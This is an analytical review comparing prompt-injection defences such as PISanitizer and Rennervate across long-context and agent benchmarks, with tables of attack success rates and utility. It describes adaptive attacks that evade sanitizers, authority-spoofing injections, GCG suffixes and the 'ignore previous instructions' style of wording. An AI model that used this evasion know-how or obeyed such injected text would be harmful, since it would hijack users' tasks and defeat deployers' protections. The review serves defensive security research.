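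Their tests of individual parts, all on Dolly, show the same trade-off as AttnDA between fitting the training data and handling new tasks. Replacing the two pooling steps with one step over the output tokens raised accuracy on FIPI from 97.88% to 99.53%, but lowered it from 93.85% to 81.20% on one unfamiliar task pair. Using 16 residual blocks instead of two also helped slightly on FIPI, but lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on another pair. A defender who tests only on familiar examples could therefore choose the detector that does worse on new tasks. The mean filter helped everywhere, most of all on unfamiliar tasks, where removing it lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

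### One output token or several

Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of output tokens that the Dolly detector reads. Its accuracy on FIPI was 80.85% with one token, 92.96% with two, 96.65% with four and 97.62% with eight, and reading more than eight added little. PISanitizer reads only one token, which looks like a poor choice given these results.

However, Rennervate's model generates that token while answering the user, whereas PISanitizer's model is set up to follow any instructions in the context. PISanitizer's model should therefore be more likely to attend to an injected instruction from the start.

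The measurements also differ, since detection accuracy counts clean texts that the detector wrongly flags, while PISanitizer's ASR counts attacks that still work after deletion. Zhong and colleagues changed the number of tokens by cutting the input or padding it with zeros, and they don't say whether they retrained the detector each time. If they didn't, some of the lost accuracy with one token could be due to input that differs from the detector's training data.

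The results therefore don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to test PISanitizer with two or four tokens. The extra tokens would take little compute and might reveal instructions that take effect after the opening word.

### Choosing between a rule and a trained detector

| Method | What it produces | Examples it needs | Model whose attention it reads | Texts in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
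| PISanitizer | Text without the suspected tokens | None for training; clean texts help to set the threshold | Any suitable open model | Single paragraphs to prompts of 20,000 tokens |
| Attention Tracker | An alarm | 30 sentences and their attacked copies, plus examples to set the threshold | The backend model | Mostly short texts |
| AttnTrace | A ranking of passages | None | The backend model or an open substitute | Retrieved passages and documents of 10,000 words or more |
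| Rennervate | An alarm and text without the suspected tokens | 100,000 training examples with labelled tokens | The backend model | Sentences and short paragraphs |

PISanitizer is the easier choice for a closed backend model, because its tests already include closed models protected by a small open one. Zhong and colleagues suggest running Rennervate on a substitute such as ChatGLM-6B, which fits on one consumer graphics card. But in their main tests, each detector protected the model whose attention it read, so it is less clear how well a substitute would work.

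Changing the model also takes more work with Rennervate. The defender has to run the new model on the training examples, collect its attention weights and train another detector. PISanitizer needs no change for a new backend model, and a new sanitizing model mainly requires a new threshold.

For long documents, the evidence for PISanitizer is much stronger. Rennervate's false alarm rate of 0.84% on LLaMA3 is low for a short text, but a long document has many more places for a mistake. Each mistake might remove only a few words, but those could be the name of the dataset the reader asked about. Rennervate's attention weights for an 8,000-token paper would also take about 524 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 16 megabytes for PISanitizer.

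Rennervate is a better fit for applications that handle short texts with an open model, especially if the defender can collect realistic attacks on the application. Because the model's input includes the user's request, a trained detector could in principle learn to leave harmless instructions in place, such as the steps of a recipe that the user wants to summarize. PISanitizer has no information about the request, so it can't tell these instructions from injected ones. Rennervate can also get this wrong, and it flagged a harmless role-playing prompt that contained instructions for a task.

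The published results don't show whether Rennervate or PISanitizer works better on the same inputs. Zhong and colleagues compared Rennervate with 15 other defences, but not with PISanitizer. A defender who could use either should test both on a few hundred of the application's own documents, with and without injections.

A defender could also keep PISanitizer's sanitization instruction and grouping rule, but replace the plain average over heads with coefficients learned from labelled examples, as AttnDA does. This method would have about a thousand learned parameters, compared with Rennervate's half a million or more. The AgentDojo results suggest that the labelled examples should come from the application being defended.

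## How well it removes fixed attacks, and at what cost

### The test on six long-context datasets

For their main test, Geng and colleagues used six datasets from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs. They randomly picked 100 of the 200 samples in each dataset and inserted an attack at a random position in each context. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the sanitizing model and the backend model.

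GPT-4o wrote the wrong answer that each injected instruction was meant to elicit, except on the two summarization datasets. On those datasets, the target answer was always an apology that the context was too long to summarize, so a successful attack left the user without a summary.

The table shows the results for the combined attack. Utility without an attack appears only once because it was the same with and without PISanitizer on every dataset.

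| Dataset and task | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, PISanitizer | ASR, no defence | ASR, PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (questions about a research paper) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| HotpotQA (questions that draw on several documents) | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| GovReport (summary of a government report) | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
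| MultiNews (summary of several news articles) | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| LCC (next line of a program) | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| PassageRetrieval (which of 30 paragraphs a summary describes) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

PISanitizer stopped nearly every attack, and utility returned to within 0.02 of its normal level on every dataset except code. Across the other five fixed attacks, the highest ASR after sanitization was 0.04, which the naive attack reached on HotpotQA and on code.

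An ASR of zero in 100 samples doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, a benchmark of injections in long documents, calculate that a 95% confidence interval from 100 samples can extend about 9.6 percentage points to each side. They use Wilson's method, which for zero successes in n samples gives an upper limit of

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate (ASR) is 3.7%. PISanitizer let through two of 600 combined attacks across all six datasets, which gives an upper limit of about 1.2%. To show that the ASR is below 1%, a defender needs about 380 attacked documents with no successful attacks. These limits account only for chance in the choice of samples, so they don't cover other attacks or other kinds of document.

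A low ASR with a defence is also weak evidence that the defence works if the attack rarely succeeds without it. In another test, the injected instruction was to print "Hacked!". With the combined attack, the undefended model did so at most 10% of the time on any dataset, and never on GovReport, so PISanitizer had little to prevent. Injected classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, were a better test. On Qasper, HotpotQA and PassageRetrieval, they succeeded 66% to 77% of the time without a defence and never after sanitization.

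### Other defences on the same documents

Geng and colleagues ran several other defences on the same samples. Meta-SecAlign is the model fine-tuned to favour the user's task. PromptArmor uses an LLM to find the injected text, then removes it. PromptLocate runs the detector DataSentinel, then classifies segments of the document to find the injection. DataFilter is a model trained to reproduce its input without injected instructions.

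The table gives averages over the six datasets. The utility column mixes several measures, so it is useful only for comparing one defence with another. The times are for a complete answer on an H100 graphics processor.

| Defence | Utility, no attack | ASR, combined | ASR, GCG | Seconds, no attack | Seconds, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 9.55 | 10.05 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 14.85 | 15.01 |
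| PromptArmor | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 10.75 | 13.78 |
| PromptLocate | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 761.20 | 633.61 |
| DataFilter | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 15.86 | 16.77 |
| PISanitizer | 0.49 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 10.14 | 12.03 |

PromptLocate is the only other defence that stops nearly all the attacks, but it takes more than ten minutes per document and deletes much of the text needed for the tasks. On PassageRetrieval without an attack, it lowered utility from 1.00 to 0.27 because DataSentinel wrongly flags clean long documents, so PromptLocate searches them for injections that aren't there.

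Meta-SecAlign's average covers widely varying results. The combined attack never succeeded against it on the two summarization datasets, but succeeded 58% of the time on Qasper and 56% on HotpotQA. In LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign on every one of their synthetic research papers, where the injected instruction asked for a high review score.

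The GCG column isn't a fair comparison between Meta-SecAlign and PISanitizer. GCG uses the backend model's gradients, and Meta-SecAlign is itself the backend model, so the attacker optimizes directly against the defence. With PISanitizer, the attacker optimizes against an ordinary Llama model and ignores the sanitizing step. In these tests the same Llama model also did the sanitizing, so a suffix that made the backend more likely to follow the injection probably also made the injection easier to find.

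PromptArmor and DataFilter may also do better in other settings. PromptArmor had no public code, so Geng and colleagues wrote their own version, which used GPT-4o to look for injections. DataFilter's developers designed it mainly for agents that handle fairly short texts.

### Results with larger backend models

Geng and colleagues repeated the combined attack with six more backend models, still using the small Llama model to sanitize. Across all seven models and six datasets, the highest ASR after sanitization was 0.02.

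Most of these tests show little for the strongest models, because the attack seldom worked even without a defence. GPT-5 with no defence followed at most 1% of the injections on four of the six datasets. The exception was code, where every model was vulnerable.

| Backend model, writing code | ASR, no defence | ASR, PISanitizer | Utility under attack, PISanitizer | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
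| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Sanitization reduced utility less for the larger models than for Llama-3.1-8B, although the same model sanitized the text for all of them. The larger models may be better at filling in a few missing tokens.

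Small differences in utility may not reflect how well a model answers questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 with no defence scored 0.84 under attack but only 0.81 on clean documents. An attack is unlikely to make a model better at answering questions. The attack's order to output only an answer may have led GPT-5 to write shorter answers, which tend to get a higher F1 score.

All seven models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may resist these plain injections better, which would leave fewer successful attacks for the defence to prevent. Or they may follow injected instructions that an 8-billion-parameter model fails to detect.

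### Accuracy token by token

ASR shows whether enough of an injection was gone to disable it. Precision and recall show how accurately PISanitizer chose what to delete:

precision = injected tokens deleted / all tokens deleted

recall = injected tokens deleted / all injected tokens.

PISanitizer averaged 0.80 precision and 0.90 recall over the six datasets and six fixed attacks. Suppose the research paper with the hidden sentence is 8,000 tokens long and the injection takes up 40 of them. At these rates, PISanitizer deletes 0.90 × 40 = 36 injected tokens and leaves 4. Those 36 are 80% of what it deletes, so it deletes 45 tokens in total. The other 9 belong to the paper and are about 0.1% of its real text. Losing them matters only if the injection is next to the words that answer the reader's question.

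The F1 score for deletion is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It would be 0.85 if every document had the average precision and recall, but Geng and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.82. Some documents must therefore have had much lower precision or recall than others.

Recall was higher for more forceful attacks. Averaged over the datasets, it was about 0.80 for the naive attack, 0.91 for context ignoring, 0.93 for the combined attack and 0.96 for GCG. This fits the expectation that more effective instructions attract more attention, though the attacks also differ in length and wording.

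Precision didn't rise in the same way. For GCG on PassageRetrieval, recall was 0.98 but precision only 0.52, so almost half of the deleted tokens were harmless. Utility was still 0.97, probably because a model can recognize which paragraph a summary describes even when some words are missing.

The method was weakest on code, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.53 under the naive attack. At those rates, it would delete about 21 tokens of a 40-token injection and leave 19. It would also delete about 17 tokens of the program, or a line or two. The wrong answer in these injections was itself a line of code, which may have made the boundary harder to find.

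Geng and colleagues suspect that code loses utility because it is more sensitive to small deletions. Deletion accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because precision and recall on code were much better under the combined attack (0.74 and 0.88) than under the naive attack, but utility was 0.37 under both. Fragments of the injection left in the program may also confuse the model.

### Time and hardware

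PISanitizer takes 1.8 seconds on average to sanitize a long context, but this figure seems to average three quite different cases. Compared with no defence, it added 0.59 seconds per answer on clean documents, 1.98 seconds under the combined attack and 2.79 seconds under GCG, for a mean of 1.79 seconds.

The extra passes over attacked documents probably explain much of the difference. The figure for clean documents is the most reliable, because the backend model does the same work with and without the defence.

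Most applications receive far more clean documents than attacked ones, so their average time should be close to the time for a clean document. If one document in a hundred contained a combined attack, the average would be about 0.60 seconds, 6% more than an answer takes with no defence.

A company that uses a closed model over the internet must also pay to run the sanitizing model itself. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up about 16 gigabytes of memory, and processing the document takes more. A company that already runs its own models may have room, but a small one might have to rent a graphics processor.

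### Short texts

PISanitizer stopped strong attacks on the three short benchmarks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 59% of the time on AlpacaFarm, 99% on SQuAD v2 and 96% on Dolly, and utility fell to 0.01 or less. On TaskTracker, another injection benchmark, sanitization reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%.

Utility recovered less when the attacker added data for the injected task to work on, because PISanitizer left some of that data in the context. On the benchmark that introduced the combined attack, PISanitizer reduced the ASR from 0.75 to zero, but utility recovered only to 0.67, compared with 0.76 without an attack.

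### More realistic injected tasks

Geng and colleagues presented PIArena, a harder test, at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. It isn't independent, since all five of its authors had also worked on PISanitizer.

PIArena has 1,700 samples across 13 datasets, which include single-paragraph questions, search results, long reports and code. GPT-5 wrote an injected task to suit each sample, in the style of the surrounding text and ideally in fewer than 30 tokens. The tasks are split equally among four kinds, including phishing links and advertisements.

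The attacker either inserts this task unchanged, which PIArena calls the direct attack, or wraps it in the combined attack. The backend model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct unless a defence requires another. The table gives averages over all 13 datasets.

| Defence | Utility, no attack | ASR, combined | ASR, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
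| DataFilter | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

PISanitizer again preserved utility on clean documents, but it stopped fewer attacks than in the earlier tests. Without a defence, the direct attack was weaker than the combined attack, but it got past PISanitizer almost three times as often. A plain request that suits the document probably attracts less attention than an order to ignore previous instructions.

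Meta-SecAlign stopped more of the direct attacks, but its utility was considerably lower. Part of that gap may be due to the difference in underlying models, since Meta-SecAlign is a separate model built on Llama and most of the other defences protected a Qwen model.

The direct attack worked best on summarization tasks. After sanitization, it succeeded on 25% of GovReport samples and 21% of MultiNews samples, but only 2% of the long HotpotQA samples. The naive attack in the PISanitizer paper also has nothing around the instruction, but it succeeded on 0% of GovReport samples and 1% of MultiNews samples.

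Geng and colleagues also ran GCG on MultiNews in PIArena. PISanitizer reduced its ASR from 0.63 to 0.11, and DataFilter reduced it to 0.04. In the earlier paper, PISanitizer did better, with 0.00 against DataFilter's 0.21. The order reversed possibly because the attacker now optimized the suffix on Qwen, so the suffix no longer helped the Llama sanitizing model detect the injection. The injected tasks also changed, so the results don't isolate the cause.

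The choice of benchmark can also change which defence looks best. On SEP, a set of everyday questions with simple injected tasks, DataFilter had a utility of 0.98 under attack and an ASR of 0.01, compared with 0.90 and 0.03 for PISanitizer. But DataFilter did much worse on PIArena's own datasets.

### How the two papers count a success

The two papers' different scoring rules could explain some of the gap between their results. PIArena's judge evaluates the whole response, so a summary that ends with the attacker's advertisement counts as a successful attack. For fixed answers, the PISanitizer paper used a check of the opening words, which would miss attacker text at the end of a response.

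Checking only the beginning of a response can miss many successful attacks. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* reports new attack success rates for SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, based on whether the injected task appears anywhere in the response. On AlpacaFarm, the naive attack succeeded 37.98% of the time and the context-ignoring attack 21.63%. In many cases the model started on the user's task and carried out the injected one later.

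For PISanitizer, the counting rule doesn't seem to be the main reason for the higher figures. Geng and colleagues had already used a judge that read whole responses when they injected everyday instructions with the combined attack, and the ASR on GovReport and MultiNews was zero. With PIArena's tasks and the same attack, it was 0.03 and 0.07. The larger increase, to 0.25 and 0.21, came from removing the wrapper and stating the task plainly, with the judge unchanged. The two papers used different backend models and judges, which could explain some of the smaller increase from zero.

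PIArena's rule has its own weaknesses. The judge is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that also generates most of the responses. It marked 3% of the clean samples from one set of search questions as successful attacks, because some of the users' own tasks resembled the injected ones. Across all the datasets, the rate was about 1%, too low to change the comparison.

### Tests by other teams

All published tests of PISanitizer appear to come from its developers or teams connected to them. *Beyond Over-Refusal* mentions it among the sanitization methods, but compares its own detector only with other detectors. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach*, from the University of Utah, compares its method with nine defences, none of which is PISanitizer. The code for PISanitizer and PIArena is public, so other researchers could repeat the tests.

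A simple keyword filter can also stop many injections. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested ways to remove instruction-like passages from texts, using six models and 17 kinds of injection. A filter that deleted sentences and paragraphs containing suspicious keywords or phrases reduced how often the models followed these passages from 87.7% to 12.6%, without removing any clean text.

Geng and colleagues didn't compare PISanitizer with a filter like this. The filter would probably catch many context-ignoring and combined attacks, which repeat stock phrases, so those attacks are a fairly easy test for PISanitizer. The naive and direct attacks contain no such phrases, so they better test whether reading attention weights is worth the trouble.

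In LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues introduced authority spoofing, a fixed attack that is stronger than the combined attack. The injected text claims to come from someone in charge, such as a conference's organizing committee or a senior engineer. Against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, authority spoofing succeeded 70% of the time on email summaries and 87% on code reviews, compared with 25% and 33% for the combined attack. In the benchmark's research paper example, the injected text says the committee has accepted the paper, praises the method and then asks for a high rating. Much of that text is false statements rather than instructions, so PISanitizer might delete the request and leave the praise, which could still influence the review.

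## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The attacks in the previous tests did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence needs an injected instruction that survives sanitization and that the backend model then obeys.

### The attacker's dilemma

Geng and colleagues argue that an attacker's attempt to evade PISanitizer conflicts with the attempt to control the backend model. The more strongly an instruction compels models, the more likely the sanitizing model is to follow it. When the sanitizing model follows an instruction, it attends to the instruction's tokens, and PISanitizer deletes them. PISanitizer will therefore probably delete a forceful instruction. A weaker one may escape deletion, but the backend model will probably ignore it.

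The fixed attacks in PIArena fit this argument. The combined attack's forceful wording helped it against an undefended model but made it easier to remove than the direct attack.

However, the argument has an unstated premise. The backend model reads the text with the target instruction, but the sanitizing model reads it with the sanitization instruction. The dilemma holds only if, whenever a model follows injected text under the target instruction, it would also follow and attend to that text under the sanitization instruction.

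Let B be the event that the backend model would obey the injected text, and D the event that PISanitizer deletes enough of that text to disable it. The ASR after sanitization is then roughly

P(B and not D) = P(B) × P(not D | B).

The dilemma implies that the last factor is small for every text an attacker could write, but the tests used fixed attacks and show only that it is small for those. For the combined attack on HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.01, so the last factor was about 0.015.

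Geng and colleagues assert the premise when they explain their design but don't test it separately. The premise is plausible because the sanitization instruction is broad. A model that obeys an injected command while answering a question should also obey it when told to do anything the text says.

But the effect of a sentence also depends on the model's task, and PISanitizer relies on this to keep useful text. An attacker could also benefit from this dependence if some injected text influences a model only while it works on the user's task.

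### Six adaptive attacks from the developers

Geng and colleagues tested four hand-written and two optimized attacks on 100 HotpotQA questions. The same Llama-3.1-8B model sanitized the context and answered the questions.

| Aim of the attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, PISanitizer | Utility, PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction so that a copy survives | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Stay inactive during sanitization | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
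| Make the model disregard the sanitization instruction | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Disrupt the grouping of injected tokens | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Optimized to gain obedience and lower attention | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Optimized only to lower attention | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

PISanitizer kept the ASR at or below 0.04, and utility stayed close to its normal level of 0.59. Geng and colleagues explain that the sanitization instruction is hard to switch off from inside the text because an order to disregard it is also an instruction, and a model has to attend to that order to obey it.

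These attacks were not very strong, though. Three of the four hand-written ones succeeded only 35% to 40% of the time without a defence. This fits the dilemma, since hiding the instruction seems to have made it less effective. But none of the six did better against PISanitizer than the naive attack, which also reached 0.04 on HotpotQA. The results don't show whether the defence is hard to evade or these were poor attempts to evade it.

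The optimized attacks have the same problem. Ordinary GCG succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended model. When the search also had to lower attention, the success rate was 62%, slightly below the combined attack's 66%, even though the optimized attack included the combined attack's wording. The search therefore seems not to have made the model any more likely to follow the injected instruction. Geng and colleagues found the two aims hard to optimize together and suggest that they conflicted. Five hundred rounds of this kind of search may also have been too few.

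A failed search for attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, reports that its search found no successful attack for most combinations of model and defence. The search had no successes to learn from, so *RAISED* doesn't count the result as evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks.

These tests also checked only the beginning of each output. Four successes in 100 questions are compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%, by the Wilson method.

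### Rewriting the injection after each failure

Geng and colleagues built a stronger adaptive attack for PIArena. It uses a language model to rewrite the injected task, tries the result on the defended application, and revises it based on the response. The attack doesn't need the backend model's parameters, but against a sanitizer it needs the sanitized text to tell whether the defence removed the injection or the backend model ignored it.

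The table compares this attack with the direct attack, which inserts the injected task unchanged. It includes the six long-context datasets and one of the seven with shorter contexts. PIArena lists Meta-SecAlign as SecAlign++.

| Dataset | Adaptive ASR, no defence | Direct ASR, PISanitizer | Adaptive ASR, PISanitizer | Adaptive ASR, Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
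| HotpotQA (long) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GovReport | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| MultiNews | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| LCC | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| PassageRetrieval | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD v2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

PISanitizer stopped few of these attacks, and none on the two summarization datasets, GovReport and MultiNews. Even on PassageRetrieval, where it did best, more than half succeeded. The attack is also quick. On one set of Dolly questions, it took an average of 1.5 iterations per sample against PISanitizer, compared with 4.6 against Meta-SecAlign. The average time was about eight seconds per sample.

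These results contradict the dilemma as a general rule. The adaptive attack was the most effective against an undefended model and also the best at surviving sanitization. Dividing each attack's ASR with PISanitizer by its ASR without a defence gives a rough survival rate of about 6% for the combined attack, 20% for the direct attack and 87% for the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack's rate is only approximate because the rewriting produces different texts when there is no defence.

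The direct and adaptive attacks used the same documents, injected tasks, backend model and judge, so none of these can explain the rise in success rate from 0.11 to 0.86. But the adaptive attack gets more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, 17 attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success.

The new attack's success must depend on how it rewrites the text as well as on how many attempts it makes. Geng and colleagues also tested PAIR and TAP, two automated searches first developed for jailbreaks. Both revise an attack repeatedly, but each reached an ASR of only 0.05 against PISanitizer on SQuAD v2, compared with 0.85 for the new attack.

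Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a successful one. This effect seems small, since the ASR for Meta-SecAlign was only 0.02 on the long HotpotQA documents, where nearly every search used all its attempts.

PIArena's average utility under this attack is unreliable because PIArena reports a utility of 0.0 for all six long-context datasets, whatever the defence. That can't be right for Meta-SecAlign on the long HotpotQA documents, where 98% of the attacks failed and the model scored 0.47 without an attack. The zeros may stand for missing measurements. The figures for the seven datasets with shorter contexts look more plausible. On those, utility with PISanitizer was 0.37 to 0.50 under the adaptive attack, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 without an attack.

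Meta-SecAlign held up much better, although it has lower utility on clean documents. Its ASR of 0.21 may not be the worst case, since *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write injections and found that leading defences couldn't both resist it and keep high utility. Other tests from 2026 show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the highest ASR for each defence rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on average, though the paper ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases selected as vulnerable. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised attack success against browser agents from a few percent to an average of 79%.

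### How much the attacker needs to know

PISanitizer's code and default sanitizing model are public, so attackers can test injections on a private copy, even though they normally can't see what a deployed sanitizer leaves of the text they plant on a web page. The sanitized text doesn't depend on the user's question, so they can check whether an injection survives without knowing what the user will ask.

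The attacker still has to make the backend model follow the injected instruction. In PIArena, each search used one document, one user task and the actual backend model. An attacker who has to guess the user's task would need text that works for many tasks, so the ASR might be lower than 0.86.

A defender could keep the sanitizing model and the deletion threshold secret, which would make an attacker's private copy of the defence less accurate. Geng and colleagues didn't test whether this helps. Secrecy would offer little protection if the attacker could send documents to the real application and see its answers.

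### Possible reasons for the gap

PIArena doesn't isolate why the adaptive attack succeeds, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The premise fails for text that influences a model under the target instruction but not under the sanitization instruction. The attack would tend to find such text because it keeps rewriting the injection until the backend model obeys and PISanitizer has left enough of the injection in place. Some texts may also work on Qwen3-4B, PIArena's backend model, but not on the Llama model that PISanitizer uses by default. This couldn't happen in the six earlier tests, where one Llama model was both the sanitizing model and the backend model.

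The sanitizing model might also follow the injected text without giving it much direct attention, if the influence reaches the output through other tokens.

PISanitizer generates only one output token, so it may miss an injected instruction that takes effect at the end of a response. PIArena's judge would still detect the result. The attack success rate was highest for summaries, which have room for additions, and lowest on PassageRetrieval, where the answer only has to identify a paragraph.

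But the direct attack shows the same pattern with no defence. It succeeded 85% of the time on GovReport and 80% on MultiNews, but only 17% on PassageRetrieval. Models may be easier to divert when they write summaries.

Zhong and colleagues found that Rennervate was more accurate when it read more output tokens, which gives this explanation some support. The explanation is less convincing for PISanitizer, because its model has no user task to start on.

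The rewritten injection may look like part of the document instead of an order, and PISanitizer does little against text that contains no instruction. When Geng and colleagues planted false statements in search results, PISanitizer reduced the attack success rate only from 0.81 to 0.67.

However, the adaptive attack succeeded only when the response carried out the injected task, such as including an advertisement or a false error message. The injected text must still have led the model to do something, even if it didn't look like a command. The premise can fail if the sanitizing model treats such text as ordinary content.

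A researcher could test these explanations by giving the successful texts to the sanitizing model with the sanitization instruction and having it write a full response. If the model doesn't carry out the injected task, the premise has failed. If it does, and the injected tokens get high scores only later in the output, PISanitizer could catch more attacks by reading more of the response. If it carries out the task but the scores stay low throughout, direct attention is a poor measure of influence for these texts. Repeating the test with Qwen as the sanitizing model would show how much the difference between the models matters.

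### Rennervate's adaptive tests

Rennervate reads the backend model's attention while it performs the user's task, so it doesn't depend on the same premise. An attacker instead has to write text that the model will follow but that the trained detector misclassifies as ordinary data.

Zhong and colleagues tested Rennervate against two attacks, PAIR and TAP, using 100 injected examples for each. PAIR could make up to 20 attempts per example and TAP up to 70. Without a defence, both attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on all five backend models. With Rennervate, PAIR succeeded 19% of the time on LLaMA3 and TAP succeeded 9% of the time. On the other four models, neither attack succeeded more than 2% of the time.

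The LLaMA3 result is clearly higher than the 0.2% that Zhong and colleagues measured with fixed attacks. With 100 examples, the true rate for PAIR could be from about 12% to 28%. LLaMA3 is the newest of the five models, so its result is probably the most relevant to current applications.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a version of GCG on LLaMA2 that used gradients from both the model and the detector, aiming to make the model obey the injected instruction and the detector label every token as clean. The ASR was between 0% and 5% on five datasets, compared with 93% or more without a defence. But ordinary GCG, which ignored the detector, had reached 0% to 7% on the same datasets. Targeting the detector as well gave the attacker almost no advantage, so this search, like the optimized attacks on PISanitizer, may have been too weak to test the defence properly.

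Rennervate could also have a weakness that PAIR and TAP did not expose. In PIArena, PISanitizer looked robust to these two methods on SQuAD v2, but the rewriting attack succeeded 85% of the time. PIArena did not test Rennervate, so its results don't show whether a trained detector would withstand the stronger attack.

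## Harmless text deleted and harmful text left in

PISanitizer deletes text that a model would act on, whether or not the text is malicious, so it can remove an instruction that the user wants the model to follow. It also tends to leave false statements, because they don't tell the model to do anything. If an attacker supplies data along with an instruction, PISanitizer can delete the instruction and leave some of the data.

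### Instructions the user needs

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a bill, and the bill includes instructions to transfer the money to a particular account. The agent needs those instructions to pay the bill. The sanitizing model doesn't receive the user's request, only a document with instructions to send money.

Geng and colleagues encountered this problem in AgentDojo when they sanitized the tool results of a GPT-4o agent. Without an attack, utility fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In 11 of the 13 cases where sanitization affected the result, they found instructions that the task needed.

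Under attack, PISanitizer reduced the ASR from 0.48 to 0.03 and raised utility from 0.40 to 0.67. Whether it helps overall depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of tasks is attacked, average utility is

0.82(1 − p) + 0.40p without the defence, and 0.71(1 − p) + 0.67p with it.

The two are equal when p is about 0.29, and most agents probably face far fewer attacks than that. If attackers targeted 1% of tasks, PISanitizer would cause about 106 extra failures in every 1,000 tasks and prevent four or five successful attacks. That could be a good trade for an agent with access to a bank account, but a poor one if the worst an attack could do is insert an advertisement into a summary.

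InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so its results can't show whether deleting harmless text makes the agent less useful. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent's model, the attack success rate fell from 0.37 to 0.02 in the PISanitizer paper and from 0.29 to 0.03 in PIArena.

### Agents that depend on what they read

PIArena (Geng et al.) also tested defences on AgentDojo, AgentDyn (a newer benchmark with longer tasks) and WASP (a benchmark for agents that use websites).

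| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn ASR | WASP utility | WASP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| PISanitizer | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| DataFilter | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| PromptArmor | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

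PIArena gives one utility figure per benchmark and doesn't state whether an attack was present. One almost certainly was, since the description covers only attacked runs. The AgentDojo figure of 0.52 with no defence is also closer to what others have measured under attack. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-4o's utility on AgentDojo as 0.47 under the benchmark's default attack and 0.69 without an attack.

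This makes the AgentDyn result worse than it looks. On AgentDojo, removing the attacks let the agent finish more of its tasks. On AgentDyn, PISanitizer reduced the ASR by about as much, but utility fell from 0.56 to 0.43, so deleting useful text must have hurt utility more than stopping attacks helped it. The loss would probably be larger on clean tasks, where there are no attacks to stop.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to read at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as "Please log in first" on a checkout page. They argue that older benchmarks rarely contain such instructions, so a defence can score well on them by ignoring every instruction it finds. Two filters they tested, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced utility on AgentDyn to almost nothing.

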